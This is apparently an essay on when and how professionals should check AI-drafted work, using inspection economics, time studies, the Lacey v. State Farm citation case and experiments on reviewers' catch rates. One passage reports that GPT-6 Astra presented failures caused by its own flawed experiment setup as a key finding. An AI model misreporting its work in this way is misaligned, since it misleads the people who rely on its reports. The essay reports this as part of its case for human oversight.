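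With 590 minutes at stake, the one-minute check that a cited work exists is worth doing if more than 0.17 percent of citations are invented. Princeton researchers measured a far higher rate, 6.57 percent, for GPT-5.1. The three-minute check of a copied figure is worth doing if more than 0.5 percent of figures are wrong, and the eight-minute check that a source supports a claim is worth doing if more than 1.4 percent of claims are unsupported. A wrong page number takes 5 minutes to correct now and 20 minutes later, so a one-minute check is worth doing only if more than 6.7 percent of page numbers are wrong.

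### What time studies have found

*GDPval*, an OpenAI study by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), measured how long it took to do and to review 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal memo or building a sales forecast. Experts estimated that the tasks took them 404 minutes on average. Other experts took 109 minutes to assess the results the first time they graded a task. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes for each draft, and the graders preferred its version to the expert's 39 percent of the time.

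The result depends heavily on what happens to the other 61 percent. If the expert redoes all of them from scratch, the average task takes 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. Allowing repeated attempts before the expert takes over raises this to 1.39. If no draft needs repair, the average falls to 113.5 minutes, or 3.56 times as fast. Lijo gives 1.12 and 3.56 as the bounds for a single attempt and contrasts them with OpenAI's announcement that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, a figure that leaves out review and repair.

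The lower bound is probably too pessimistic, because a draft can lose to the expert's version and still be usable. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked further experts to rate GPT-5's losing drafts, about 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If experts had to redo only the drafts rated that poorly, and could send out the rest unchanged, the speedup would be about 2.2. But a client might well send back some drafts that raters called acceptable but subpar. The calculation also leaves out the harm from defects that the reviewer misses, which could be large.

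If an expert still spent 109 minutes reviewing each result, even an instant and flawless model would make the work only 3.7 times as fast. The 109 minutes are only a rough estimate of checking time, because the graders were ranking rival versions of the same work. Opening every source in a report with many citations could take longer, while a supervisor who knows the project could need less time. A weak model can slow the work down overall. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5 percent of comparisons, the single-attempt speedup was 0.87.

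Shorter instructions don't necessarily save time either. In another test, the researchers cut the prompts to 42 percent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, so the time saved on writing instructions (P) can be lost to extra checking and repair.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of people working faster with AI but making more mistakes. The researchers ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, using the April 2023 version of GPT-4. About half the consultants worked on a business problem with figures and interviews, which the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would need human guidance.

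| Group | Correct answers | Average time (minutes) | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 37.7 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 30.9 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and advice on prompting | 60% | 26.2 | 7.3 |

The consultants with GPT-4 were wrong more often, but their answers scored higher for coherence. A manager who judged the work by how well it read would have preferred the less accurate groups. Lijo calculates that using GPT-4 was worthwhile on this task only if somebody could later catch and undo a wrong answer with less than about 48 minutes of a consultant's time. Bad advice on a client's strategy would usually cost far more than that time is worth.

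These results are consistent with over-trust, but they don't prove it. As Lijo points out, people in an experiment might sensibly check little because a wrong answer has few consequences. The consultants had some reason to take care, though, since their performance could affect their bonuses.

The other consultants worked on product-development tasks that suited GPT-4, and they finished 25.1 percent faster and did better work. Dell'Acqua and colleagues argue that workers find it hard to tell the two kinds of task apart because both can seem equally difficult to a person. GPT-4's results can't be used to estimate current error rates, but Mollick, one of those colleagues, still finds important areas where Fable 5.2 falls well behind people.

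AI can save less time on short drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyzed the records of 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system that used AI to draft replies to patients. The drafts reduced turnaround time by 6.76 percent, although staff used only 19.4 percent of them. In *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, New York University's Tandon engineering school puts the saving at about 20 seconds per message and warns that the effort of reviewing drafts may offset it.

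The health system also generated drafts for the 80 percent of messages that received no reply, which meant four unneeded drafts for each message answered. If staff spent five seconds reading each of those four, they would lose the 20 seconds they had saved. The study was observational, so the saving may partly reflect which messages staff chose to answer with a draft.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a larger study, from 2026, of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors. In one, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux asked about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medicine might require some changes to her diet. The doctor replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. Checking the draft against her chart might not have revealed the problem. The doctor had to think about her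 symptoms, which was most of the work of writing the reply.

Tim Burdick, a doctor and co-author of the study, says colleagues report saving about 25 percent of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that a draft helps substantially only if doctors need to edit less than 30 percent of it, and that editing 75 percent may take longer than writing from scratch. The researchers haven't yet measured how long the editing takes, so these figures are rough.

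Newer models still need checking and repair on longer work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it. Hong tested Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and they also fell short.

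If Epoch would send back every draft, the error rate for those tasks is 100 percent, but delegating them can still be worthwhile if the repairs are quick. In one task, however, GPT-6 Astra set up a pilot experiment that limited the tested models to too little text, and 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fixing this would require someone to understand the experiment and run it again. By contrast, Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the test, and Epoch now partly automates it.

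An average from other people's tasks may be a poor guide to which work to delegate. Lijo reanalyzed a study in which 16 software developers took 19 percent longer on average when they could use early-2025 AI tools, and found the data consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3 to 82 percent of the 246 programming tasks. A firm has to time its own kinds of work, including the checking and repairs.

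### Dividing up the market report

For each part of the report, the analyst compares the time needed to do it by hand with the time needed to specify the task for the AI, wait for the draft, check it and fix it. The analyst also counts the likely harm from any defects that checking misses as a reason not to delegate.

Some parts are worth delegating entirely because the analyst can quickly check the result and easily fix it. These include the layout, reference formatting, and charts made from a spreadsheet the analyst has already checked. The analyst still has to check each chart against its data.

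The market description and the company profiles are worth delegating with sources attached, because they take a long time to write and most of their claims have a source of record. The instructions should require the document, page and relevant passage for every figure and claim. The analyst still has to open the original at that page, because the model could have invented the passage. If this cuts the time to check each copied figure or other fact from three minutes to two, and the time to check that a source supports a claim from eight minutes to four, it saves 150 minutes.

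The analyst should keep the parts where checking means doing the work again. Recalculating a growth rate takes as long as calculating it. To check a quotation's context, the analyst has to read the surrounding interview, and can copy the quotation while reading. The analyst also has to write the list of required points, since it is used to find what the draft leaves out. The analyst should write the recommendation too, because judging a model's version would mean weighing the evidence again. A model can then suggest objections, since poor ones take little time to dismiss.

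The minutes in this plan are assumptions, like those in the earlier list of checks:

| Part of the report | By hand | With a model: specify and wait + check + repair | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts, layout and reference format | 240 | 20 + 20 + 10 = 50 | Delegate whole |
| Market description and company profiles | 1,500 | 60 + 250 + 80 = 390 | Delegate with sources attached |
| 10 calculated figures | 50 | At least 50 | Keep |
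| 8 quotations | 60 | 10 + 40 + 10 = 60 | Keep |
| 15 required points | 90 | At least 90 | Keep |
| Recommendation | 460 | At least 460 | Keep |
| **Total** | **2,400** | **1,100 under this plan** | |

Under this plan, the analyst finishes about 2.2 times as fast as by hand. Delegating the market description and profiles saves 1,110 minutes, which is most of the gain. Two extra escaped defects in those pages, at ten hours each, would more than cancel that saving.

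## Where in the sequence each check should sit

The cost of an error depends on when somebody finds it. A wrong market size takes seconds to fix in a list of figures. The repair takes longer once the analyst has built charts on the number, and it may take days once the client has put it in a budget. But an early check can't catch errors that enter the draft later, so the analyst has to choose among several points:

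| Point | What a check there catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sources, before drafting | Outdated editions, invented works, gaps in coverage | Whatever the model gets wrong when it uses the sources |
| Extracted figures and quotations, before any prose | Wrong rows and periods, altered quotations | Wrong calculations, unsupported claims, later changes |
| Each handoff | Items that nobody has checked, drafts in the wrong version | Errors in items that the sender wrongly marked as checked |
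| Finished draft | Unsupported claims, wrong calculations, contradictions, omissions | Errors that later edits introduce |
| After the last edit | Changed wording, moved citations, charts with old numbers | Older errors in text that the edit left alone |
| Just before filing, sending or paying | Wrong file, wrong recipient, unfinished checks | Most errors of content, because there is little time to open sources |

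To check extracted items, the analyst first asks the model for a table of figures and quotations with their sources. The analyst corrects the table and then has the model write prose from it.

At a handoff, the person receiving the draft need only ask which items someone has checked against the sources, and in which version. They don't have to open every source themselves. Any item without a clear answer counts as unchecked.

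The researchers Nogueira and colleagues interviewed typically check at three points when they use AI for a literature review. They confirm that the papers the model finds are relevant, then compare its summaries with the papers, then reread the drafted text to see whether the meaning has changed. They often work across several tools and chats, and have to track sources and versions by hand.

### When an early check pays

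Factories faced the same choice long before AI. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains a rule for it that the American statistician W. Edwards Deming gave in his book *Out of the Crisis*. Under this rule, a factory inspects every part if the share of bad parts is above the break-even error rate, and none if it is below. The break-even rate here is the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing the finished product if that part is bad.

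In one of Deming's examples, a company tested every circuit that went into its televisions. A test cost 30 cents and a repair cost $30, so testing would have paid if more than 1 percent of circuits were bad. The actual share was 0.015 percent. With 60 circuits in each set, the company wasted nearly $18 per television.

Another example, closer to office work, is transactions that pass between areas of a department store. A check cost 25 cents and a mistake found later cost $500, so the threshold for checking every transaction was an error rate of 0.05 percent. The actual rate was 0.1 percent, so it was cheapest to check them all.

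For the market report, suppose the analyst has the source open at the right page and can check a figure in 1 minute. An error takes 25 minutes to fix if it is found after the charts are built, and 600 minutes if it is found after delivery. The early check therefore saves time if more than 1/25, or 4 percent, of figures are wrong. The final check saves time if more than 1/600, or about 0.17 percent, are wrong. An error caught at the final check still needs the 25-minute repair, but subtracting that from the 600 barely changes the threshold.

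Each check takes 1 minute per figure. If 2 percent of the extracted figures are wrong, the early check saves an average of half a minute per figure and the final check saves about 11.5 minutes, so the analyst should skip the early check and do the final one.

This answer depends on somebody doing the final check. Deming's rule assumes that the company tests the finished product and that a bad part makes it fail, as a bad circuit can leave a television with no picture. A report with a wrong figure still reads normally. If nobody later compares the figures with their sources, an error that passes the early point takes up 600 minutes instead of 25, and the early check also saves time when the error rate is above 0.17 percent.

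Having the analyst do only the early check takes the least time only if drafting and editing spoil no more than about 0.09 percent of figures, or one in 1,150. Few firms could be confident of staying below that rate. If nothing went wrong after the early check, this plan would take 1 minute per figure, compared with 1.5 for the final check and its repairs.

Deming's rule also applies a single error rate to all the items. The analyst can do better by grouping them by source. If 5 percent of figures from scanned tables are wrong but only 0.5 percent of those from spreadsheets, the early check is worth doing only for the scanned tables.

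An early check is worthwhile at a much lower error rate when a source supplies many figures. Suppose 12 figures come from one statistical table, and an outdated edition would make them all wrong. Reworking them at 25 minutes each would take 300 minutes, so a one-minute check of the edition would save time on average if more than about 0.33 percent of such tables were outdated. The saving would be smaller if several of the figures shared a chart.

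Research on production lines with several stages reached similar conclusions before Deming's book appeared. Lindsay and Bishop's 1964 paper, *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, let both the place and the amount of inspection vary, and found that the cheapest plan is always one of a small set of extreme plans. White's 1966 paper, *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans*, showed that under certain conditions the best plan is to inspect either the whole batch or none of it at each stage. White found the plan with dynamic programming, which usually starts from the last stage and works backward. The example above also works backward, because the analyst has to settle the final check before working out what an early one would save.

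The rule needs a steady error rate. Papadakis, a manufacturing quality supervisor who tested it on several industrial cases in 1985, points out that it assumes the process is monitored continuously and no batches come from a period when it had gone wrong. An AI model's error rate can jump when the supplier updates the model, somebody rewrites the instructions or the sources change from spreadsheets to scans, so an average from last month's drafts may not apply to today's.

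Deming hoped that companies would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting every item. In several of Papadakis's cases, that had not happened after a long time, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

### When checks miss errors

So far, every check has found every error. Suppose instead that each one finds 80 percent of them, and that drafting and editing introduce errors into another 0.5 percent of figures. The average cost per figure, including checks, rework and errors that reach the client, is then:

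| Plan | If checks find every error (minutes) | If checks find 80% (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Early check only | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| Final check only | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Both | 2.1 | 3.3 |

The early check still wastes time when the checks are perfect, but it saves time when they are weaker. An error that gets past the early point now has a one-in-five chance of also getting past the final one, so the average time lost to it rises from 25 minutes to 140 (80 percent of 25 plus 20 percent of 600). The early check therefore saves time at error rates above about 0.9 percent, down from 4 percent.

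This calculation assumes that the two checks miss different errors. If the final check would catch everything the early one catches, the early check takes 1 minute per figure and saves only about 0.4 minutes of rework. This overlap can easily happen when the same person makes the same comparison twice. Varying the method helps. The early check might use the page the model named, while the final check might involve finding the table afresh from the statistical office's website.

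False alarms add to the time a check takes. If a one-minute check wrongly marks 2 percent of correct figures and each false alarm takes 10 minutes to clear, the check takes about 1.2 minutes per figure on average, and the error rate has to be about a fifth higher before the check saves time.

Eppen and Hurst's 1974 paper, *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, studied imperfect inspection. At each stage, the best policy was usually still to inspect in one range of conditions and not in another. Because there were exceptions, a firm that relies on several weak checks is safer comparing the total cost of whole plans, as in the table, than applying Deming's cutoff at each point separately.

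### Lacey v. State Farm

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a federal case in California, lawyers at two firms worked on a ten-page brief for several days without anyone checking all of its citations. Jacquelyn Lacey accused her insurer of denying or delaying coverage in bad faith, and the insurer was withholding documents it called privileged. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired judge, as a special master to handle the dispute. On 7 April 2025 he asked both sides for short briefs on whether he should examine some of the documents privately.

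A partner at Ellis George, one of Lacey's two law firms, was busy preparing for a trial. He put together an outline using CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI research tool, and Google Gemini, and emailed it to the other firm, K&L Gates, on 9 April. He didn't tell K&L Gates that he had used AI, and nobody there asked whether he had.

An associate at K&L Gates drafted the brief. He added cases he had found on Westlaw and verified only those. He assumed somebody had already checked the cases in the outline, partly because he had once worked at Ellis George and trusted its standards. A K&L Gates partner read the draft on 12 April and gave general comments, assuming a citation check would come before filing. Ellis George took over the final version the next day, and its partner assumed the check had been done.

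K&L Gates blocked CoCounsel and similar AI tools for lawyers who had not completed the firm's training, and neither of its lawyers on the brief had access. But this rule controlled which AI tools the firm's own lawyers could use, and the invented material arrived by email from another firm.

The lawyers filed the brief around noon on 14 April. When Wilner started looking up the authorities, he couldn't find any trace of *Booth v. Allstate* or a quotation attributed to *National Steel Products*, which is a real case. He emailed the lawyers about both at about 4 p.m., and by about 6 p.m. they had filed a corrected brief. It replaced those two items but kept about half a dozen other AI errors. In their covering email, the lawyers described the two as "inadvertently included" and did not mention AI.

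The full check came only after Wilner demanded a sworn explanation. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. On 5 May Wilner struck the briefs, refused the document orders Lacey's lawyers wanted, and told the two firms to pay $31,100. He called the episode "a collective debacle" and didn't penalize individual lawyers. He also wrote that the brief's authorities had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, and that he had come close to putting the false material in an order.

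At the one minute per citation assumed earlier, opening all 27 works would have taken less than half an hour and exposed the invented cases. Opening the works and comparing every passage would have taken about four and a half hours. The check would have taken the least time at the outline stage, because the lawyers who drafted the brief found most of the brief's cases themselves. K&L Gates could also have checked the outline's cases when they arrived, as its associate checked his own.

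Even with a check of the outline, the team would still have needed a final check. On the day of filing, an assistant noticed that the team was working from more than one draft. Ellis George filed a second version that afternoon and described the change as cosmetic. That version had stray typing in the middle of the *National Steel* quotation. The third version replaced the quotation with a real sentence from the case but kept the old page number, 489. Wilner found the sentence on page 483. The lawyers later put it on page 477 in their sworn corrections.

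### Any edit after a check reopens it

A check applies only to the version of the draft that the checker saw. If a later edit changes the checked item, the sentence around it or anything it depends on, the item must be checked again. In the market report, an editor might shorten "30 percent of online sales" to "30 percent of sales", which keeps the number but makes the claim wrong.

Other edits have effects elsewhere in the report. If the statistical office revises the market size from 2.4 to 2.5 billion dollars, Company A's share falls from 12.5 to 12 percent, and the growth rate and charts change. If the editor cuts a paragraph to save space, the report may lose its only mention of a competitor, so it needs to be checked against the list of required points again. New material has not been checked at all. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama case, for example, a partner added invented citations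 to motions that a colleague had drafted.

Locking checked items is one way to enforce the rule. The analyst can keep the figures in a spreadsheet and link the report's tables and charts to it, so nobody can retype a number by accident. Many word processors can also protect selected passages, such as quotations. Locks work well for digits and exact wording, but they would not stop the change from "online sales" to "sales", because those words are outside the locked item.

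Comparing versions catches edits made after the checks more reliably than tracked changes alone, since an editor can accept tracked changes or switch tracking off. The analyst saves a copy as soon as the checks are finished, and before delivery uses the word processor's compare function to mark every difference between that copy and the final file. For each difference, the analyst repeats the checklist items it affects.

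Rechecking is quick after a light edit by a person. It can take much longer after a model has rewritten a page, because nearly every sentence may differ. For a page with six copied figures, two quotations and three citations, rechecking the figures, the quotations and the support for each citation takes 52 minutes at the earlier rates. A request to "make this page flow better" can therefore add most of an hour of checking, even if the model introduces no errors. Polishing the language before the full check takes less time. For later changes, the analyst can ask the model for a list of proposed edits and make only the useful ones by hand.

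The researchers who spoke to Nogueira and colleagues lacked a lasting record of which AI outputs they had verified, how they had confirmed the sources, and whether later edits had changed the verified text. Some opened a new chat for each paragraph so that older text would not influence the model, which scattered the history further. Nogueira and colleagues propose a "revision ledger" that would record each change, flag shifts in meaning and prompt the researcher to approve them. They have not yet built or tested it. In the meantime, two extra columns in the checklist, for the version checked and the date, can record some of the same information.

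A deadline for edits also helps, because an editor who improves a sentence just before the report goes out will probably not think of the change as undoing a check. If the report goes out at five, the firm might close it to changes at three, after which only the person running the final comparison can alter the file.

### Whether to form a view before seeing the draft

For a copied figure, the order in which the checker reads the draft and the source hardly matters, as long as they compare the two. Order matters more for judgments, such as what a scan shows or whether a client should enter a market, because someone who reads a confident answer first may look mainly for reasons to accept it.

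In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with the help of an AI tool. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, while others had to record provisional findings before seeing them. Those who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the tool less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The researchers were surprised that the extra step did not lengthen the task.

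Going first made the radiologists more independent, which helps when the AI is wrong and hurts when it is right, but these results don't show that it makes people more accurate. The finding about time is also very uncertain, because there were only 19 participants.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's *To Trust or to Think* (2021) is a larger experiment, in which 199 participants made decisions about food with a simulated AI. It tested three ways to make people think before accepting the AI's suggestions. One required a decision before the suggestion appeared, another imposed a wait, and the third showed the suggestion only on request. Taken together, these designs reduced how often people accepted wrong suggestions, compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this most. A firm that adopts such a step should expect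 some of its staff to dislike it and look for ways around it.

Both experiments used older systems that gave short answers. A professional can't write their own full version of a 12-page report before opening the draft, since that would use up the time the model was supposed to save. It is more realistic to write a few lines before reading the model's text. The partner might note the expected recommendation, the two or three facts that would change it, and a rough range for the market size. If this takes 10 minutes and a wrong recommendation wastes at least 600 minutes, the check makes up for the time it takes if it prevents one such error in 60 reports.

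The notes have to be in writing, because it is easy to believe afterward that one expected the model's answer all along. Where the notes and the draft differ, the partner should go back to the evidence instead of assuming either is right. The analyst's list of required points, already in the plan, works similarly.

### Checks in automated chains

In some offices, the model's output goes straight to another program, which may send an email, update a customer's record or publish a post. The process may never give anyone a draft to review, so whoever sets it up also decides whether a person sees the output.

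In *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026) examined 6,003 public workflows from n8n, a tool for connecting programs into automated sequences. They followed the connections up to six steps after each model, looking for actions involving an outside service.

| What stands between the model's output and an outside action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
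| A person's approval | 167 | 2.78% |
| Only automatic steps, such as conditions or format checks | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| No detected control | 1,592 | 26.52% |
| No path to an outside action found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No traceable model step | 372 | 6.20% |

Of the 4,268 workflows whose output could reach an outside action, 3.9 percent had human approval. This figure may be too high in one respect, because Tang and colleagues counted a workflow as human-gated if any of its paths had an approval step, even if another path had none.

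In other respects, the figure may make the workflows look riskier than they are. Many public workflows are demonstrations or templates, and a company that adopts one may add its own approval step. An outside action can also be harmless. For example, one workflow in the paper sorts incoming email and saves suggested replies as drafts, so a person must still press send. The researchers studied the designs but did not observe the workflows in use.

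Deming's rule can help decide where a human check belongs. If a wrong email label takes 2 minutes to fix and a check takes 1, checking saves time only if more than half the labels are wrong. If a wrong payment takes 600 minutes to fix, the same one-minute check saves time if more than about 0.17 percent of payments are wrong. An action that can't be undone, such as sending a patient's records to a stranger, should have a check before it unless the chance of error is extremely small.

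Automatic checks in the middle of a chain can provide less protection than they appear to. Tang and colleagues describe a workflow for processing invoices. Software converts the uploaded invoice to text, a Claude model extracts fields such as the vendor and the amount due, and code then repairs the format, checks for duplicates and compares the result with a database. Ambiguous cases go to a person, who marks the invoice as paid or unpaid or archives it. But these steps don't fully compare the extracted fields with the original invoice, so a wrong amount in the right format, with no duplicate, could pass through without human review. The model also receives only the converted text, so a reviewer needs the original to catch a misread digit.

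Another workflow in the paper has a model improve a submitted text, then sends it to a person for approval by email or Slack, an office messaging service. Approved text is published, and rejected text follows a separate path. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to a manager. This step matters because a workflow that treated silence as consent would publish unchecked text whenever the reviewer was away.

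If another model shortens or translates the text after approval, the person has approved something different from what goes out. The approval step should therefore show the exact text, recipient and attachments, and it should be the last step before sending.

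## How a person should carry out the check, and how many errors people catch

An approval step protects the reader only if the approver notices the errors. Biro and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and asked them to review and edit the replies as if sending them. Four drafts contained planted errors. One misspelled a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

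PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 missed each error, and only one physician caught all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 35 to 45 percent sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since that is at most nine physicians per draft, at least four others edited each faulty draft but left the error in. In a survey afterward, 90 percent called the drafts trustworthy and 75 percent safe to use.

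The experiment was small. It had no group answering the same messages without drafts, so it can't show how many of these physicians would have missed the blood clot anyway. No real patient depended on the replies, and physicians may behave differently in real clinics. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending.

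Comparing the draft with a document would have revealed the misspelled medicine and the old vaccine advice. To catch the other two errors, the physician had to think about the patient's symptoms, because the replies would have made sense for a patient with a milder illness.

### Catch rates in other experiments

Reviewers can miss many errors even with the source open. In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians compared AI summaries with the consultations or hospital records behind them and highlighted important facts that the summaries had left out. In 38 unaided reviews, the clinicians found 50.4 percent of the omissions on average. One found 70 percent, another 63 percent and the third only 20 percent. Each review took 11.4 minutes on average.

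Some of that gap probably comes from disagreement about which facts matter. GPT-5 selected the missing facts that counted, using a human-written summary as a guide, and only about 15 percent of the sentences the clinicians highlighted were on its list. The three clinicians were co-authors of the paper, so they may have taken more care than a busy doctor would.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, asked 12 radiologists in China to find 64 errors that the researchers had planted in 100 reports. Radiologists had written the original reports, so the study tested how well people check human work. Individual readers caught between 36 and 94 percent of the errors. The four senior radiologists caught 72 to 94 percent, and the four residents, who were still in training, caught 36 to 53 percent. Each reader raised between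 two and eight false alarms.

Catch rates for the 12 omissions in that test ranged from 42 to 92 percent. Most of these omissions left an inconsistency that a reader could find within the report, such as a missing "no" before "fracture" or a finding left out of the conclusion. A missing allergy in a doctor's note leaves no such inconsistency, so these rates probably overstate how well people catch omissions in general.

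*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a similar test by Gertz and colleagues that used 200 reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3 percent of the planted errors, and less senior ones caught 80 percent.

| Checkers | What they looked for | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20 primary care physicians | Errors in four AI-drafted replies | 33% on average |
| 3 clinicians with the source open | Facts missing from AI summaries | 50% on average, 20–70% by person |
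| 12 radiologists in China | Errors planted in human-written reports | 36–94% by person |
| Radiologists in Gertz's test | Errors planted in radiology reports | 80–89% by seniority |

The studies differ too much for an average to be meaningful, but the range of catch rates matters in practice. If 2 percent of the 73 figures, citations and quotations in the market report were wrong, it would contain about 1.5 errors. A checker who caught a third of them would leave about one error in each report, while a checker who matched the best Chinese radiologist's rate would leave one in about every eleven reports.

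Some of the gap may arise because the radiologists in these tests knew that their job was to find errors, whereas Biro's physicians were answering patients. *RadMatch* (2026) had four radiologists log every error they found. They logged an average of 1.3 errors in reports with one or two planted errors, 2.7 in those with three or four, and 4.2 in those with five to seven. In 32 readings of reports without planted errors, they logged only three errors in total. These counts suggest that the radiologists found most of the planted errors, but they don't give an exact catch rate, because some of the logged errors may not have been planted.

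Nearly all these measurements come from medicine. In law and journalism, the evidence consists mainly of errors that people missed, such as those documented in the court decisions in Charlotin's database. A catch rate can't be calculated from these alone, because nobody counts the errors that lawyers and editors removed before filing or publication.

The evidence from research is somewhat better, though it has the same gap. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI program to look for mistakes in published papers about AI, and human researchers then checked its findings for 60 of them. They confirmed 263 mistakes, an average of more than four per paper, and judged 86 more substantive. The papers' authors and any reviewers had missed all 263. The program also missed 40 percent of the mistakes the researchers planted in a separate test, so the 60 papers probably contain more.

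### How clinicians correct AI notes

Doctors who use AI scribes report correcting many of the notes, but the share they correct varies widely. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, Blease, Kharko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 141 British general practitioners who were using scribes in August 2025. About 41 percent said they corrected nearly all of their notes, while 16 percent said they corrected a tenth or fewer. About 14 percent said the errors they saw had significant or critical implications.

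In the same survey, 44 percent said they found errors in 10 to 30 percent of their notes. The audit by Fox and colleagues found a similar rate, with at least one error in 31.3 percent of notes. The match offers limited reassurance, because the audit used a strict standard for what counted as an error, and doctors can't report errors they didn't notice.

Editing records give firmer numbers, but the numbers are hard to interpret. *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* (Bala, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which physicians changed a median of 9 percent of a note's words and signed nearly 15 percent of notes without edits. Bala treats the unedited notes as a sign of the temptation to stop checking, but physicians may also have read them carefully and found nothing to change, since 94.7 percent of the notes had no serious errors.

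Human review can remove errors. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of speech-recognition notes in which review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. It also reports that clinicians in simulations averaged 4.5 minutes editing a scribe's draft. Most of the doctors who responded to Blease and colleagues see at least 26 patients a day, so editing a draft for each patient at that pace would take them nearly two hours a day.

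### Why people miss errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured it. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

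When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3 to 24.8 percent among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. All were qualified to read the images and could have ignored the suggestion.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI. The review also cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. This is another reason to require a page reference for every claim in a draft, since a reference makes the claim easier to check and reject.

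Workload probably adds to the problem. Senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review more than 100 reports a day on average, according to *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, which lists fatigue among the causes of reporting errors. In the test by Shen and colleagues, the fastest radiologist spent about three hours on 100 reports, and the slowest spent more than five. But neither paper isolates the effect of fatigue.

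People checking a model's work can also become less alert when it rarely makes errors. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that this may cause clinicians to miss the few errors that do occur. Psychologists have measured a related pattern, the *low-prevalence effect*, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

In the best-known experiment, from 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when about one in a hundred did. In later experiments, Wolfe's group found that when tools were rare, people could still distinguish images with tools from those without about as well, but were more willing to answer that nothing was there.

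| Images with a tool | Tools missed | All images with a missed tool |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 16% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 30% | 0.3% |

The last column is the product of the other two. As tools became rarer, people missed a larger share of them but fewer in total. If people check drafts in the same way, fewer errors will get past them when the model is more accurate, but the number will fall by a smaller proportion than the model's error rate.

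It is unclear how well this carries over from pictures to text. Biro and colleagues suspected that the 14 sound drafts had lowered the physicians' vigilance, but every physician saw the same mix, so the experiment couldn't test the idea. Their share of faulty drafts, 22 percent, was also much higher than many professionals will see. When Lijo told an AI reviewer that 3 percent of drafts had defects, though the true figure was 30 percent, it looked up 7.2 fewer source lines per draft, but that isn't direct evidence about people. A proper test would give two groups of professionals the same faulty drafts, mixed with a few sound ones for one group and many for the other.

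### Carrying out the check

The evidence suggests using a procedure that gives the checker few chances to decide that a page looks fine. No trial has tested the whole procedure below, and some of it is inferred from the experiments above.

The checker works from the item list rather than the prose. To someone reading the market report from the top, a market size that fits the argument seems right, but the list shows "market size, 2025" without that argument. The checker can also go through the list source by source, opening each document once and checking every item that depends on it.

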